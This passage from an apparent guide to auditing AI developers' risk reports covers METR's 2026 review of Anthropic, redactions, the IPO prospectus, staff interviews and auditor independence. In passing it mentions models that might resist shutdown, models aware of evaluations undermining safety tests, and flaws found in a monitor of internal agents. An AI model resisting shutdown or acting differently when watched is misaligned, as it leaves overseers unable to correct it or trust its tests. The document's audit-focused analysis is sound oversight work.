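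Outsiders can't check the forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and Bot Mutiny lists details of forecasts among the missing items. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

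### The risk report and the share prospectus

Auditors compare what a company tells different audiences about its risks. Dull documents, such as budgets, are often the most useful. If the register's estimate of theft risk is based on new monitoring stopping 80% of thefts, but the security budget doesn't fund anyone to read the alerts, the estimate is probably too low. But the budget may be out of date, or another team may be paying for the staff.

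Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might resist shutdown in the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Risk factors take up about 80 of the 261 pages in the prospectus's main body. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also considers it possible that its models will develop too quickly for adequate safety measures. Yet the August risk report rated the risk from misalignment "low", as Axios reported.

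These statements can all be true. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) was filed under the Securities Act of 1933, which lets investors sue over a material misstatement or omission. Lawyers therefore include almost anything that could go badly wrong, usually without saying how likely it is. The prospectus also covers the company's whole future, while the August risk report covers events up to 15 July 2026. A 0.5% risk could reasonably appear as "low" in the report and as a stark warning in the prospectus.

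A company writes its prospectus to attract buyers as well as to protect itself from lawsuits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks Anthropic played down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary ones. Counting pages or frightening words therefore won't show which document better reflects what the company believes.

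Specific claims are easier to compare. In the prospectus, Anthropic calls models' possible awareness of its evaluations "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". In the August risk report, it argued that such awareness only partly undermines its assessment of misalignment. The two descriptions might mean the same thing, so an auditor would ask the people who wrote each document how much they think awareness weakens the tests, and would report a finding if the figures behind the two documents differed.

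### Interviewing dissenters

By this stage the auditor can ask about particular changes instead of general impressions. The auditor should interview each person alone and include people who have left the company. It is useful to ask what figure the person first wrote down, what changed it, and what test would settle the disagreement. The auditor should put the same questions to people who agreed with the final estimate, because dissenters may have a grievance or be wrong.

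Suppose two of the five specialists on stolen weights first wrote down estimates above 1%, and the minutes record no new evidence before the group agreed on 0.8%. The change is worth reporting, though a colleague may have persuaded them with a good argument that nobody wrote down. The auditor should also ask about warnings that are missing from the register. Casar's office asked Anthropic whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned that it was at risk of incidents like the break-ins.

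Interviewers can easily get an answer to the wrong question. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and estimated that the overall pace of progress had only doubled. Cotra argues that the two figures fit together well, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments, which AI doesn't speed up, and new ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Doubling the pace of progress might therefore take roughly a tenfold increase in the speed of research work.

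Auditors should also record their own disagreements. Most, but not all, of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

### Access and independence

Most of these tests need old versions of the register, unredacted evidence or private conversations with staff. For its 2025 *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could compare them. It acknowledged at the time that its practices would not have held up against a developer who tried to manipulate the review.

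The arrangements improved in 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. They saw test scores for unreleased models, training data and internal forecasts. According to Brinsa, they did not ask for or receive access to the models themselves.

Anthropic kept some control over what METR could examine. It could decline individual requests, and midway through the review it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but an auditor who can't choose what to check may end up checking only what the company is comfortable with.

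Auditors' right to publish matters as much as their access. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section of the August report, Anthropic could veto the whole review. The company announced better terms in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. Those redactions can still remove the evidence that readers most need. A regulator could read the full version and confirm that the redactions don't change the conclusion.

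Financial ties and job prospects can also weaken an auditor's independence. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also disclosed that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions, though disclosure alone can't remove that pressure.

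Audits work better when someone other than the audited managers can order them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of the risk reports but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about the August report. Auditors also need to return after a company says it has fixed a problem. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected live systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

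### Wording a finding

An auditor who can't show intent should describe the pattern, its effect and the correction. For the invented company, a finding might read as follows:

> Twelve catastrophic entries have likelihoods between 0.5% and 1.5%, and eleven of them are below the board's 1% threshold. Owners lowered six of those eleven estimates in the month before a release without recording new evidence, and the auditors could not establish why. Outside specialists who did not know the threshold put five of the six above 1%. The board should review all six before the next release.

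Someone else could check each of these facts, and the recommendation makes sense whether the cause was dishonesty, wishful thinking or a careless process. The claim "Owners manipulated the register" would go beyond the evidence, while the statement "Some estimates are subject to uncertainty" would be true of any register and would give the board nothing to act on.

METR's wording in November is a good model. METR found it "plausible" that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, agreed that risk was low, and said where redactions affected its conclusions, without guessing at motives. Its May review of Anthropic's February report set another useful precedent. METR published both its original review and an updated one for the revised report, and explained the differences, so readers could also check what the reviewer had changed.

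An auditor who finds a message asking a risk owner to bring a likelihood estimate below 1% should preserve the message and pass it to someone with the authority to investigate. The people involved should have a chance to explain it, because the request might have been to strengthen the controls until the risk really was below 1%.

The report should also list the tests that found nothing. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the register was compiled honestly.
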